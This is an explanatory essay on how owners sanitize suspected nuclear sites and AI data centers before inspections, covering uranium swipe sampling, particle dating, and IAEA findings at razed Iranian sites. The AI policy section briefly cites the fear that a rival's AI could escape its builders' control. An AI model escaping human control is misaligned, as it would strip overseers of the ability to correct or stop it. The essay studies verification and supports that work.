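# Sanitizing a suspected data center compared with sanitizing a suspected nuclear site

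## What it means to clean a suspected site

In arms control, sanitizing a site means removing or altering evidence of past activity there before inspectors arrive or between their visits. Usually, one government suspects that a building in another country houses forbidden work and asks for an inspection. The owner hears of the request, or guesses that one is coming, and has days or months to clean the site before inspectors enter.

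Nuclear inspectors have dealt with sites that were cleaned to remove evidence, including several in Iran, and have sometimes still found microscopic particles of uranium. Whether evidence would survive a clean-up is now also a question for large data centers, because some researchers want states to limit, or at least check, the training of the most powerful AI models. Training leaves no uranium, and whether it leaves anything as useful to an inspector depends on what traces remain, where, and for how long.

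The owner of a suspected site gets a head start because it takes time to get from a suspicion to a visit. Baker (2023) describes the nuclear procedure in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. States declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly check the declared plants. To find secret plants, the agency relies on voluntary tips from national intelligence services and its own limited information, and it must identify a suspect site before it can investigate. It investigates such sites far more often in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lowers the political bar to these visits. Politics can also add to the delay. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), who worked from a database of 33 arms control treaties, observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial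 Intelligence?* that states tend not to call a formal challenge inspection, a visit that one party demands on suspicion, when a great power backs the suspected violator.

### A uranium site and a data center

Nuclear inspectors follow uranium and plutonium because, as Baker explains, getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Both metals are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. A suspected nuclear site is therefore usually a place where people may have handled uranium, perhaps by changing its chemical form or enriching it. Enriching uranium means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction.

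A data center does arithmetic, and its raw materials are data and electricity. An AI model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and the program that runs them. At the start of a training run, the weights are more or less random. The program feeds in a batch of examples, for instance passages of text, and has the model predict each next word. It compares the predictions with the real words, calculates which way to move each weight to make the predictions slightly better, and moves the weights a small step that way. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months, and the run produces a file of weights.

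Current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Ordinary processors would take far too long to process them, so developers use accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do many multiplications at once. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, count the use of thousands of these chips for multiple months as large-scale. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that operators could one day declare their hardware much as nuclear plants list their material. Her inventory includes the equipment around the chips, such as host processors, memory, storage units, networking hardware and cooling systems. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to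 Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator, continuously draw about 10 megawatts, which the building then has to get rid of as heat.

The main difficulty for an inspector is that the same machines can start on something else the morning after a training run ends. Sarin has no civilian use, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, whereas one cluster of GPUs can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so finding the chips is weak evidence of a violation. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Under such a rule, an inspector would have to establish what the chips had computed, because only one of two identical data centers could be in violation, for a run it finished months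 earlier.

### Who needs the answer

The people who want to know what a late inspection can show belong to two camps that disagree about most other things.

One camp relies on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power will not let a rival build an AI that could give it lasting dominance or escape its control. They expect states to sabotage such projects, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their example of an escalation ladder starts with espionage and rises through covert tampering with training runs, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centers to wider hostilities. They think the threat of sabotage also gives a state leverage to demand inspections, so that it need not decide whether to attack based on espionage alone. Better information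 would lower the risk of striking a data center that only runs consumer services.

That risk grows if states lose the options that are gentler than missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI projects will become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missiles alone, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable, and misreading a cleaned building could start a war.

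Data centers have recently been attacked in ordinary wars. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's own. Two of the Yandex sites handled both everyday cloud services and AI work, and Russians across the country had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating the streets. A state that bombed such a site to stop a suspected training run would do the same damage even if no run was taking place.

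The other camp wants agreements with inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves dismiss a treaty without verification as toothless. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and their enforcement, and found on-site inspectors in seven and challenge inspections in six. Many of the proposals also call for arrangements made in advance. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and his co-authors work, lists keeping chip logs for later audit, re-running a sample of past computations on trusted hardware, and classifying workloads by their power draw. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, judges that with serious effort states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years, and one scheme it describes would need purpose-built hardware inside the buildings. If nobody makes that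 effort in time, or a building was never part of the scheme, the remaining option is a late inspection of an unprepared building.

Governments have gone much less far than either camp. In mid-November 2026, the United States and China were preparing to discuss how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026; "SI" is Washington's current term for AI). An emergency channel for serious incidents, under discussion since September, was not yet working. After the two presidents met, the US Treasury secretary spoke of an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Inspectors have decades of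 experience with suspect nuclear sites, while work on suspected data centers is still at the planning stage.

### Four ways to clean a site

Sanitizing takes four forms, and an owner in a hurry may well use all of them.

The simplest way to clean a suspected site is to remove objects. At a uranium site, these could be centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, or the containers that held it. At a data center, they would be racks of accelerators and the storage units next to them. Removal takes labor and vehicles, and the equipment still exists somewhere else, where someone may find it. The room it came from also still has its bolt holes and oversized power supply.

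Objects also shed material onto their surroundings, so an owner may then destroy surfaces by grinding down concrete, stripping paint, replacing ducts, scraping off topsoil, or demolishing the whole building. In a data center, the surfaces that matter most are inside the storage devices. Companies routinely shred or overwrite these when they retire equipment, which the industry calls media sanitization. Shredding a disk destroys both a surface and a record, whereas the owner of a chemical plant has to deal with the stained floor and the logbook separately.

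Erasing records means destroying descriptions of the work, whether people wrote them or machines produced them. These include logbooks, door-access lists, camera footage, delivery notes and computer files. Even blowing up a site does not erase records that have copies elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that after the Iranian strikes, Amazon concluded it could not restore data that had existed only at two of the damaged sites, but most customers were able to resume work elsewhere from backups and other copies.

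The fourth form is a cover story, which can change what people take the evidence to mean without removing it. The owner might claim that a plant that made a weapons ingredient was making fertilizer, or that a hall of accelerators that trained a forbidden model spent the year answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather. Such a story is easiest to sustain when it is partly true, as it would be at a site like the two Yandex ones, where a real cloud business shared the building with AI work. The owner may also need to add props to the site, such as a rewritten logbook or suitable machinery, as well as take things away.

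None of these acts proves guilt. Firms wipe disks to protect their customers, and owners demolish old buildings. Explicit bans on concealment are also uncommon. The treaty database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used contains seven clauses prohibiting it, all in treaties between two states. These clauses appear to be mainly about satellites and other remote surveillance, so they are a poor guide to what cleaning or demolition a state may carry out before a multinational team arrives.

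### Five properties of a trace

A trace is anything an activity leaves behind that someone can later use to infer that the activity took place. It may be a stain, a smell, a file, or an invoice held by another company. How useful a trace is to an inspector depends on five properties.

The trace should persist, both in how long it stays readable and in how much cleaning it withstands. A trace can last a long time without withstanding cleaning, or the reverse. Chalk writing will last for years on the blackboard of an abandoned school, but one pass of a wet cloth removes it. Cigarette smoke in car seats survives a thorough vacuuming, then fades by itself over the following months.

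It is also better if the activity leaves the trace whether or not anyone wants it to. Frying fish makes a kitchen smell even if the cook would rather hide the meal, but a cook who wanted to hide it would not record it in a diary.

An inspector must also be able to tell from the trace what people did. A warm oven shows that somebody heated something, and a burnt crust of rye bread on the rack narrows that down to baking rye bread.

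Evidence also differs in how firmly it is tied to a place. If a room's floorboards are original, a scorch mark in them must have come from heat in that room. A cookbook with greasy pages is good evidence that somebody cooked, but the book could have come from any kitchen.

Finally, the trace should be hard to forge. Tree rings are better evidence of age than a date written on the back of a photograph, because they are much harder to fake. An owner may fabricate signs of innocent work, or an accuser may plant signs of guilty work.

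Few everyday traces have all five. A till receipt shows the goods, the shop and the minute of the sale, but the buyer can throw it away and anyone with a printer can fake one. The smell of fish is very hard to prevent and easy to recognize, but it is gone by the next evening.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the properties affect what an inspector can conclude. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that forbidden work took place in a building. Such work leaves a certain mark 95 percent of the time, and 1 percent of innocent buildings have the same mark by accident. If nobody has cleaned the building and she finds no mark, then by Bayes' rule, the chance that forbidden work took place there is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99), or about 5 percent.

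If guilty owners clean without her noticing, and cleaning removes the mark four times in five, the mark survives in only 19 of 100 guilty buildings. When she finds nothing, the probability of guilt is now 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.99), or 45 percent, close to the 50 percent she began with. When she finds the mark, the probability is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.01), or 95 percent. Cleaning therefore takes away most of her ability to clear anyone, but a mark that survives it is still strong evidence of guilt.

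All of this assumes that innocent buildings seldom carry the mark. If half of them do, because the mark is vague or easy to fake, finding it in a building that nobody has cleaned raises her estimate only from 50 percent to 66 percent.

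## How uranium particles survive a clean-up and what they reveal

According to the Joint Research Centre's *Environmental sample analysis*, the IAEA's dust sampling is based on the principle that every process that handles uranium releases a little of it, however leak-tight the equipment. The Joint Research Centre is the European Commission's science service, and its laboratory in Karlsruhe analyzes dust for the IAEA. The particles that laboratories look for are typically about a micrometer (a thousandth of a millimeter) across, far too small to see.

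How the grains get out depends on the form of the uranium. Pouring, grinding or pressing uranium oxide powder raises dust. Cutting uranium metal throws off fine shavings, which react with air and crumble into oxide. Centrifuges enrich a gas, uranium hexafluoride or UF₆, and they run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak in the machines mostly draws air in. A little gas still escapes when workers connect and disconnect the cylinders that feed the plant. It reacts at once with moisture in the air:

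UF₆ + 2 H₂O → UO₂F₂ + 4 HF

The first product, uranyl fluoride, is a solid that drifts away as fine particles. Kips, Crowhurst and colleagues, in *Characterization of Uranium Oxyfluoride Particles for Nuclear Safeguards*, attribute the fluorine-bearing uranium particles on inspectors' samples to small releases of this kind.

Freshly formed grains may be much smaller than a micrometer. *Morphological Characterization of Uranyl Fluoride Particles via Atomic Force Microscopy*, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports sizes that peak below 4 nanometers in dry air and reach 20 nanometers in humid air. Earlier work with electron microscopes gave sizes of 300 to 1,000 nanometers. The larger grains may be clumps of the smaller ones. If so, this helps inspectors, because a single 20-nanometer grain has only about 50,000 uranium atoms, too few for most of the measurements they need.

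Air currents carry uranium particles around the building until they settle. They end up on top of ducts and light fittings, in cracks in the concrete, in drains and bolt threads, under the next coat of paint, and on people's clothes.

### One grain in numbers

A sphere of uranium dioxide, the oxide in most reactor fuel, with a diameter of one micrometer has a volume of 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ cubic centimeters. At a density of 11 grams per cubic centimeter, it weighs 5.7 picograms (trillionths of a gram). Uranium makes up 88 percent of the mass, so the particle contains about 5 picograms of uranium, or 13 billion atoms.

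If the uranium is natural, 0.72 percent of those atoms, or about 92 million, are uranium-235. Another 0.0054 percent, or about 690,000, are uranium-234, an isotope that matters for dating. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238.

Neither a cleaner nor an inspector could find such a grain with a radiation detector. Uranium decays so slowly that, on average, one uranium atom in the grain decays every three months. According to the Joint Research Centre, one advantage of this is that laboratories can easily send the samples to one another.

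### Taking the sample

Inspectors collect dust on a swipe sample, a cotton cloth 10 centimeters square that they wipe across a surface. Each swipe picks up millions of dust particles, according to Wagman in *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* (IAEA, 2022). The agency can also test soil, water and plants. *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (IAEA Bulletin, 2002), by the then head of the agency's clean laboratory, explains why it came to prefer swipes. Soil and plants usually come from some distance away, where the uranium is heavily diluted, while inspectors can often take swipes inside the building. Swipes are also compact, and an inspector can take several from one spot.

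The best places to swipe are those a cleaner would miss. Writing for the Arms Control Association in 2015, Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, listed cracks, drains and machinery among the surfaces to swipe, as well as walls and floors.

Because the method can detect a single grain, dust on an inspector's sleeve from an enrichment plant visited last month could lead to a false accusation against the next country inspected. The agency therefore assembles its swipe kits in a clean room and checks that the cloths are free of uranium and plutonium before sending them out. On site, Wagman explains, inspectors first swipe their own clothing so that the laboratory can recognize anything they brought with them. They then work in pairs, with one handling the dirty swipes and the other the equipment.

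Rauf describes kits of six swipes, which go back into a plastic bag after use. Inspectors fill three or more of these bags at each location and seal them there. They can leave one sealed bag in the country as a control, in case the government later disputes the result.

Staff at the IAEA's laboratories in Seibersdorf, near Vienna, replace the labels so that analysts do not know which country the dust came from. They screen the swipes and send them to at least two laboratories. The IAEA lists members of its laboratory network in nine countries: Australia, Brazil, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2021, inspectors took more than 470 environmental samples, and 16 outside laboratories analyzed about 80 percent of them.

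The agency also checks the laboratories by mixing in blank swipes, which should produce no finding, and "spiked" swipes, which contain a known amount of nuclear material and should produce one. The analysts cannot tell these from the real swipes. According to Rauf, the results from all the laboratories must match before the agency reports that uranium was present or absent. This rule makes it hard for a government to blame a finding on a hostile laboratory. But when a site has very few grains left, the results may not match, because the laboratories receive different cloths from the same spot and one cloth may have picked up the only grain.

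### Finding one grain among millions

A laboratory can analyze a swipe in two ways, and the agency usually orders both. In bulk analysis, technicians dissolve the whole cloth and measure the total uranium and its average isotopic composition. This takes three to four weeks per sample on average, according to Wagman. Bulk analysis is good at detecting uranium, but the average can hide a single enriched grain. Suppose a cloth holds 100 nanograms of natural uranium from ordinary dust and one 5-picogram grain of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The grain raises the average share of uranium-235 only from 0.720 to 0.724 percent.

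Particle analysis measures the grains one at a time and usually takes a few days. The main instrument is a large-geometry secondary ion mass spectrometer, or LG-SIMS. Technicians vacuum the dust off the cloth and onto a small flat disk. The instrument fires a beam of ions at the disk, knocking atoms off the surface and giving some of them an electric charge. A magnet then bends the paths of the lighter charged atoms more sharply than those of the heavier ones, so detectors can count each isotope separately.

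The laboratory examines the disk twice. An automated scan first locates the uranium grains among millions of specks of ordinary dust and estimates how enriched each is. The review *Secondary Ion Mass Spectral Imaging of Metals and Alloys* describes a test on mixed uranium standards in which this scan found around 2,200 uranium particles. An analyst then aims a narrow beam at each grain of interest to measure all its uranium isotopes precisely. The Karlsruhe laboratory can do both steps within 24 hours. Nikkinen, Sangely and colleagues at the IAEA note in *The Benefits of LG-SIMS Automated Particle Measurement (APM) Screening Data* that the agency cannot base a finding on the scan alone and must take the precise measurements into account.

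The agency can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material, according to Wagman. A uranium dioxide grain containing a trillionth of a gram of uranium is about 0.6 micrometers across, so the grain in the example is easily large enough to detect. The number of samples that laboratories can analyze is a tighter limit than sensitivity. Karlsruhe analyzes about 100 a year. *Single Particle Uranium Analysis by Triple Quadrupole Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry* (2026), which proposes another instrument, describes both particle methods now in use as expensive and slow.

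### What the isotopes and the shape reveal

The share of uranium-235 shows whether anyone has enriched the uranium, and how far. Most power reactors use uranium at 3 to 5 percent, uranium at 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. A single grain is enough for a good measurement. If the instrument detects 4 percent of the 92 million uranium-235 atoms in the example, it counts about 3.7 million, with a chance variation of about one part in 2,000.

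Enrichment also produces waste with less uranium-235 than natural uranium, and this waste can be just as informative. In Iraq in 1991, analysts found extremely depleted uranium that, according to the IAEA Bulletin, could only have come from electromagnetic separation, a method no country was then known to use.

Uranium's isotopic ratio is harder for an owner to falsify than a logbook. Burning uranium, dissolving it in acid or leaving it in the rain changes its chemistry but has almost no effect on the proportions of its isotopes. To change those, the owner would have to enrich the uranium again or blend it with other uranium.

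Natural uranium contains almost no uranium-236, which forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting. A grain with a measurable amount therefore contains some uranium that has been inside a reactor and was later recovered from used fuel. The site's owner did not necessarily recover it. Recovered uranium leaves residues in an enrichment plant, and later batches of fresh uranium pick them up.

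Another reactor-made isotope, uranium-232, can help with that ambiguity. Zsigrai, Nguyen and Berlizov (2015), in *Gamma-spectrometric determination of 232U in uranium-bearing materials*, compared the ratio of uranium-232 to uranium-235 with the level of enrichment. This comparison shows whether material was made from recovered uranium or only contaminated with it. However, they measured gamma rays from whole items, and a single micrometer-sized grain emits far too little radiation for this method.

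Natural uranium is harder to interpret because it occurs in all soil and rock, and purifying it does not change its share of uranium-235. Inspectors therefore need to examine the grain's chemistry and shape. A grain of nearly pure uranium oxide is unlikely to have come from weathered rock, where other minerals surround the uranium. The IAEA calls these nearly pure grains anthropogenic, or made by people.

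Fluorine in a particle narrows the possibilities further. Kips and Leenaers, who made test particles by letting UF₆ react with moist air, call it a valuable indicator of undeclared enrichment. It isn't proof, because the plants that prepare UF₆ for enrichment also release UF₆. The fluorine also disappears over the years, faster in heat and ultraviolet light, so an old particle may have lost it.

A particle's shape depends partly on the conditions of the release. *Sampling and characterization of aerosols formed in the atmospheric hydrolysis of UF6* describes experiments that released UF6 gas into closed volumes, where the shape and size of the particles varied with humidity and the time since release. Shape can therefore support a claim about where a particle came from, but it is weaker evidence than the particle's isotopes.

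### Why dating is so much harder

A government that admits to old experiments but denies recent ones makes the age of a particle crucial. Uranium has a natural clock. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 with a half-life of about 245,600 years, and chemists remove the thorium when they purify uranium. The thorium then builds up again from zero. Over periods much shorter than the half-life, the age in years is simply

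t = (thorium-230 atoms / uranium-234 atoms) / (2.822 × 10⁻⁶)

where the last number is the fraction of uranium-234 that decays each year.

The example grain started with about 690,000 atoms of uranium-234. After 16 years, about 31 of them (690,000 × 2.822 × 10⁻⁶ × 16) have become thorium. In *Uranium particle age dating, aggregation, and model age best estimators*, Groopman, Williamson and colleagues (2025) assume in their simulations that the detector registers about 3.9 percent of the atoms, so 31 atoms would produce roughly one count. Their own detector, which has very little noise, still averages 0.6 false counts per measurement. A single count is therefore about as likely to be noise as thorium, and the grain could be new or decades old.

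Larger grains are much better for dating, because doubling the diameter gives eight times as many atoms. JAEA, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, dated a particle about a hundredth of a millimeter across, which is ten times wider than the example and has about a thousand times the material. Enriched uranium also helps, since enrichment concentrates uranium-234 along with uranium-235. Groopman and colleagues use a highly enriched reference material purified in January 1958. A 5-picogram particle of it now contains about 5 attograms (millionths of a picogram) of thorium-230, or about 13,000 atoms.

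If the grains are small and natural, an analyst can still pool them. Szakal, Simons and colleagues (2019), in *Advances in age-dating of individual uranium particles*, showed that adding up the counts from isotopically identical particles reduces the uncertainty as much as measuring one larger particle would. A hundred grains like the example would yield about 100 real counts on top of 60 false ones, which is enough to date them to within roughly two years either way. Pooling is valid only if the grains come from the same batch. Otherwise the result is an average of several ages, which may not match the age of any batch.

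Szakal and colleagues tested the method on materials between 15 and 60 years old, and on particles as small as 0.6 micrometers. Groopman and colleagues then tried it on very young material. They had a laboratory take uranium that had been purified in 1989, purify it again on September 1, 2021, and turn it into uniform particles. They measured 91 of these over the next three and a half years. The measured ages rose in step with the true ages but were all about two and a half months too high. The second purification had removed 99.3 percent of the thorium that had built up over 32 years, and the remaining 0.7 percent made the particles appear older than they were.

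A secret plant may purify its uranium less carefully than a national laboratory, and its particles would then look older than they are. This bias helps a government that wants to attribute all the particles to activity in the distant past. *Presence of Undeclared Natural Uranium at the Turquz-Abad Nuclear Weaponization Storage Location* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2019) reports that two particles from a warehouse in Tehran dated from no later than 2004. The bias affects how much weight to give such reports. If those particles were natural uranium, they were presumably well over a micrometer across, since smaller ones would have had almost no thorium to count.

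Groopman and colleagues point out that the dating error in years keeps growing as a particle ages, even though it shrinks as a share of the age because more thorium builds up. Two batches made a year apart may therefore be distinguishable at first but not decades later. The measurement also uses up most of the particle, so the same grain can't be measured again.

Plutonium is easier to date than uranium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, has a half-life of only about 14 years and decays into americium-241. The IAEA Bulletin describes using the buildup of americium to check whether anyone has recently separated plutonium at a plant that is supposed to be shut.

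### Why washing fails and demolition can work

The uranium atoms in a particle last far longer than any inspection. Half of a sample of uranium-238 remains after 4.5 billion years, and half of a sample of uranium-235 after 700 million. *Uranium from German Nuclear Power Projects of the 1940s* describes an analysis of metal from the German wartime reactor program, including a slice of a uranium cube from a museum in Haigerloch. The metal's isotopes and age could still be measured decades later.

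A particle's isotopes can still be measured after a clean-up, but it is much less certain that an inspector will be able to find the particle. Uranyl fluoride dissolves readily in water, and rain can carry it away, while uranium dioxide barely dissolves. Grains also leave on shoes and in ventilation air, or end up under new concrete.

Washing a room tends to fail because there are so many uranium grains and the last ones are the hardest to remove. The force that a water jet or cloth exerts on a grain depends on the grain's exposed area, while the force holding it to the wall depends roughly on its diameter. Halving the diameter cuts the first force to a quarter but the second only to a half, so the finest dust is the hardest to dislodge. A cloth cannot reach grains in cracks and pores. Cleaning can also spread grains, because wash water can carry them into the drains and a mop can carry them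 into the next room.

Suppose workers spill one milligram of uranium dioxide, a barely visible amount, and it spreads as about 170 million one-micrometer grains over 500 square meters of floor, walls and equipment. If inspectors later swipe five square meters and pick up half of the grains there, they collect 0.5 percent of the grains still in the room.

If the cleaners have removed 99.99 percent of the grains, about 17,000 remain and the inspectors can expect to collect 87. Even if only one grain in a million remains, about 170 in the whole room, they have a 58 percent chance of collecting at least one. The real odds are higher if they swipe the cracks and drains, where surviving grains are concentrated, and lower if they swipe the middle of a freshly scrubbed floor.

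Rauf writes that no state can confidently erase all signs of nuclear material from a place where people have used it. This seems about right for a building that is still standing. The Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure* reported that Kalaye, a workshop near Tehran, was off-limits to inspectors for months while Iran carried out major construction there, and that tests still found highly enriched uranium. The owner cannot see what he has missed, but a state with its own mass spectrometry laboratory could take its own swipe samples and keep cleaning until the tests found nothing.

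Rauf's claim is too strong when the building has been demolished. Demolition removes the grains that cleaning leaves behind, along with the cracks, paint and ducts that hold them. Removing the topsoil also removes dust that settled outdoors or fell during the demolition. Iran razed Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran, before inspectors arrived in June 2004, and sampling there failed.

Any uranium particles the excavators leave behind are also harder to find than dust indoors. A kilogram of ordinary soil contains around 3 milligrams of natural uranium, several hundred million times as much as the example grain, so bulk analysis cannot detect a grain of natural uranium in it. Particle analysis could, but only if the inspector's soil sample happened to include the grain. Enriched uranium is easier to distinguish because it does not occur naturally in soil.

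How well demolition removes uranium particles depends on how thorough it is. Albright and colleagues used satellite images to show that someone spread earth and then rubble over the Tehran warehouse site before inspectors visited in 2019, but the inspectors still found particles. Covering a surface leaves the original dust underneath and doesn't remove grains at the edges. Even when trucks haul the whole building away, its particles remain at a dump or in the truck beds.

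### Grains that came from somewhere else

Uranium grains travel, so finding one at a site shows that it got there, but not necessarily that anyone processed uranium there. Iran's atomic energy spokesman played down the warehouse particles by saying, "Particles can fly anywhere." Wind is unlikely to leave a cluster of similar grains inside a closed building, but used machinery could carry them in. An official quoted in Dawn's *Iran not cleared yet* complained that Iran had moved so much contaminated equipment that inspectors would expect to find uranium at the new sites too, so they learned little from finding it.

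Inspectors can test a state's explanation for uranium particles by comparing whole populations of them. Iran attributed enriched uranium in several of its workshops to secondhand centrifuge parts from abroad. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), the IAEA judged this plausible for most of the highly enriched particles, because they matched particles on the imported parts reasonably well. But the agency also asked why, if the imported parts were the only source, parts made in Iran had mainly low-enriched uranium on them when the imported parts had both kinds. To settle the matter, it wanted swipe samples from the places abroad where the parts had been made and stored, but a state that supplied the parts secretly has little reason to allow this.

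Finding no grains is even harder to interpret. In the hypothetical room, the inspectors collect 0.5 percent of the remaining grains. If they find none, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 600 remain, because with 600 they would expect to collect three and would collect none only about one time in twenty. Six hundred grains weigh about 3 nanograms. The inspectors therefore learn a great deal about the room's current state, but much less about how many grains it held before the cleaning.

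The strength of a negative result as evidence for the owner therefore depends on which surfaces inspectors swiped. If they find no uranium on old, cracked concrete or in an untouched ventilation duct, that is good evidence that nobody handled uranium powder in the room. A negative result from a floor poured last month is evidence only about the time since then. Neither result rules out weapons work that involves no uranium, such as testing conventional explosives or designing a bomb on a computer.

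## What inspectors found at Iranian sites that had been razed or rebuilt

Between 2003 and 2020, IAEA inspectors visited six sites in Iran that had been rebuilt, scraped or demolished, mostly shortly before they arrived. They clearly identified uranium at four sites, found two ambiguous grains at a fifth, and found nothing at the sixth.

At four of the six sites, the suspected work ended in 2003. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) summarizes information the agency had received that Iran halted a weapons program called the AMAD Plan in late 2003 and kept full records of the work. According to the same information, Iran then cleaned or disposed of the equipment and workplaces so that little would reveal what people had done there. Iran denies that the AMAD Plan existed. The agency concluded that before the end of 2003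 Iran had an organization suited to coordinating work on a nuclear explosive.

The suspected design was an implosion bomb. Conventional explosives surround a ball of highly enriched uranium and squeeze it from all sides at once, while a small neutron source starts the chain reaction. Engineers can test most of this with natural uranium or another heavy metal in place of the enriched uranium. A test site may therefore hold only traces of natural uranium, the hardest kind to interpret, or no uranium at all.

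### Lavisan-Shian

*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) describes Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, as a former headquarters of the weapons program. The three analysts, who favor UN sanctions on Iran, say Iran cleared the site in late 2003 and early 2004. Albright's institute published satellite images of the clearance, and the IAEA used them to request access.

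Inspectors visited Lavisan-Shian on 28 June 2004, after the buildings were gone. Albright and colleagues write that the clean-up was too thorough for any sampling, and that Iran refused access to the rubble it had hauled away. Other accounts say the inspectors took soil samples, which showed no nuclear material. Either way, they found no evidence of uranium work in the ground. They later found particles of enriched uranium on equipment linked to the site, but the equipment could have picked them up elsewhere.

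Fifteen years later, documents and photographs brought the site back into the investigation. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), the agency had indications in 2019 that somebody in Iran had drilled and processed a disc of natural uranium metal in 2003, but it did not know where. In July 2019 it sent Iran questions, along with supporting documents and photographs, but got no response. It then identified the place as Lavisan-Shian by analyzing its other information.

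In 2020 the agency decided not to return to the site, because visiting a place so thoroughly cleaned and leveled would have no verification value. Its inspectors instead looked for the disc at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory, a declared facility in Tehran where Iran had made similar discs. They checked the material there in September 2020 and again in November 2021, but could not identify the disc among those in storage. They also could not rule out that someone had melted it and recast it into the laboratory's declared stock.

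The agency nevertheless concluded that Iran had drilled at least one uranium disc at Lavisan-Shian in 2003 to make metal flakes, and had chemically processed the flakes there at least twice. The ten available discs weighed about a kilogram each. If the work released a millionth of one disc as dust, that would be a milligram of uranium, or around 200 million grains one micrometer across. If the agency is right about the disc, there was plenty of uranium dust at the site in 2003, and the razing is the most likely reason that inspectors found none in 2004.

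The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025) is the full assessment of open questions about Iran that the agency's board requested in November 2024. According to Albright and colleagues, it adds that Iran used the uranium in the flakes for neutron sources, built these into scaled implosion systems and set them off.

Iran rejects all of this in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), its official reply to the May 2025 report. It says that the city took over Lavisan-Shian to build an expressway, and that Iran gave the agency the legal papers in 2003 and 2004. It also says that the agency closed the case in 2004 and has since reopened it based on material from Israel. Iran complains that it has never seen a supporting document for the disc, which contradicts what the agency says it sent in July 2019.

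The expressway may well be real, but it does not explain the metal disc. Iran's objection to the source is stronger, because the finding depends on documents and photographs that no sample from the site has confirmed. A photograph of somebody drilling a metal disc can't establish that the metal is uranium, and the stock check at the laboratory, which could have settled the question, did not.

In early 2022 the agency told Iran that it had no more questions about Lavisan-Shian and that the issue was "no longer outstanding at that stage". It had stopped asking because it had concluded that Iran had failed to declare the uranium and the work. Albright and colleagues note that the 2025 report explicitly distinguishes between issues that are "no longer outstanding" and issues that are resolved.

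### Parchin

Parchin is a large military complex. Other governments gave the IAEA information, including satellite images, indicating that Iran had installed a large cylinder there in 2000 and then built a building around it. The cylinder matched a blast chamber in the publications of a foreign weapons expert who had been in Iran between 1996 and 2001. The chamber could contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive, enough to test how evenly an implosion system squeezes a mock bomb core. According to the same information, the building was in use until late 2003.

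The agency first asked to visit in February 2012. Over the next few years, commercial satellite images showed workers shrouding the main building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls, and replacing part of its roof. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building. Workers also demolished five other structures nearby and scraped the ground over a wide area.

Sampling took place in September 2015, more than three and a half years after the request. On 20 September the agency's director general and its head of safeguards walked through the main building. They saw no chamber, but they did see signs of recent refurbishment, a floor with an unusual cross-section and a ventilation system that looked incomplete. Replacing the old floor and ducts could have removed more evidence than even repeated washing.

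The way the agency obtained the samples also caused a dispute, because Iranian technicians did the swiping while the agency monitored them. The agency says it made sure the samples came from the right place and kept them under its usual chain of custody. Those measures guard well against someone swapping the cloths, but less well against the possibility that an Iranian technician might be less keen than an inspector to swab every crack.

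The samples weakened Iran's account of the building but did not confirm the agency's suspicion. Iran said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the laboratories found no explosive compounds or ingredients for them that would indicate long-term storage. They found two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed. In a footnote, the agency said this was too few to indicate a connection with the use of nuclear material.

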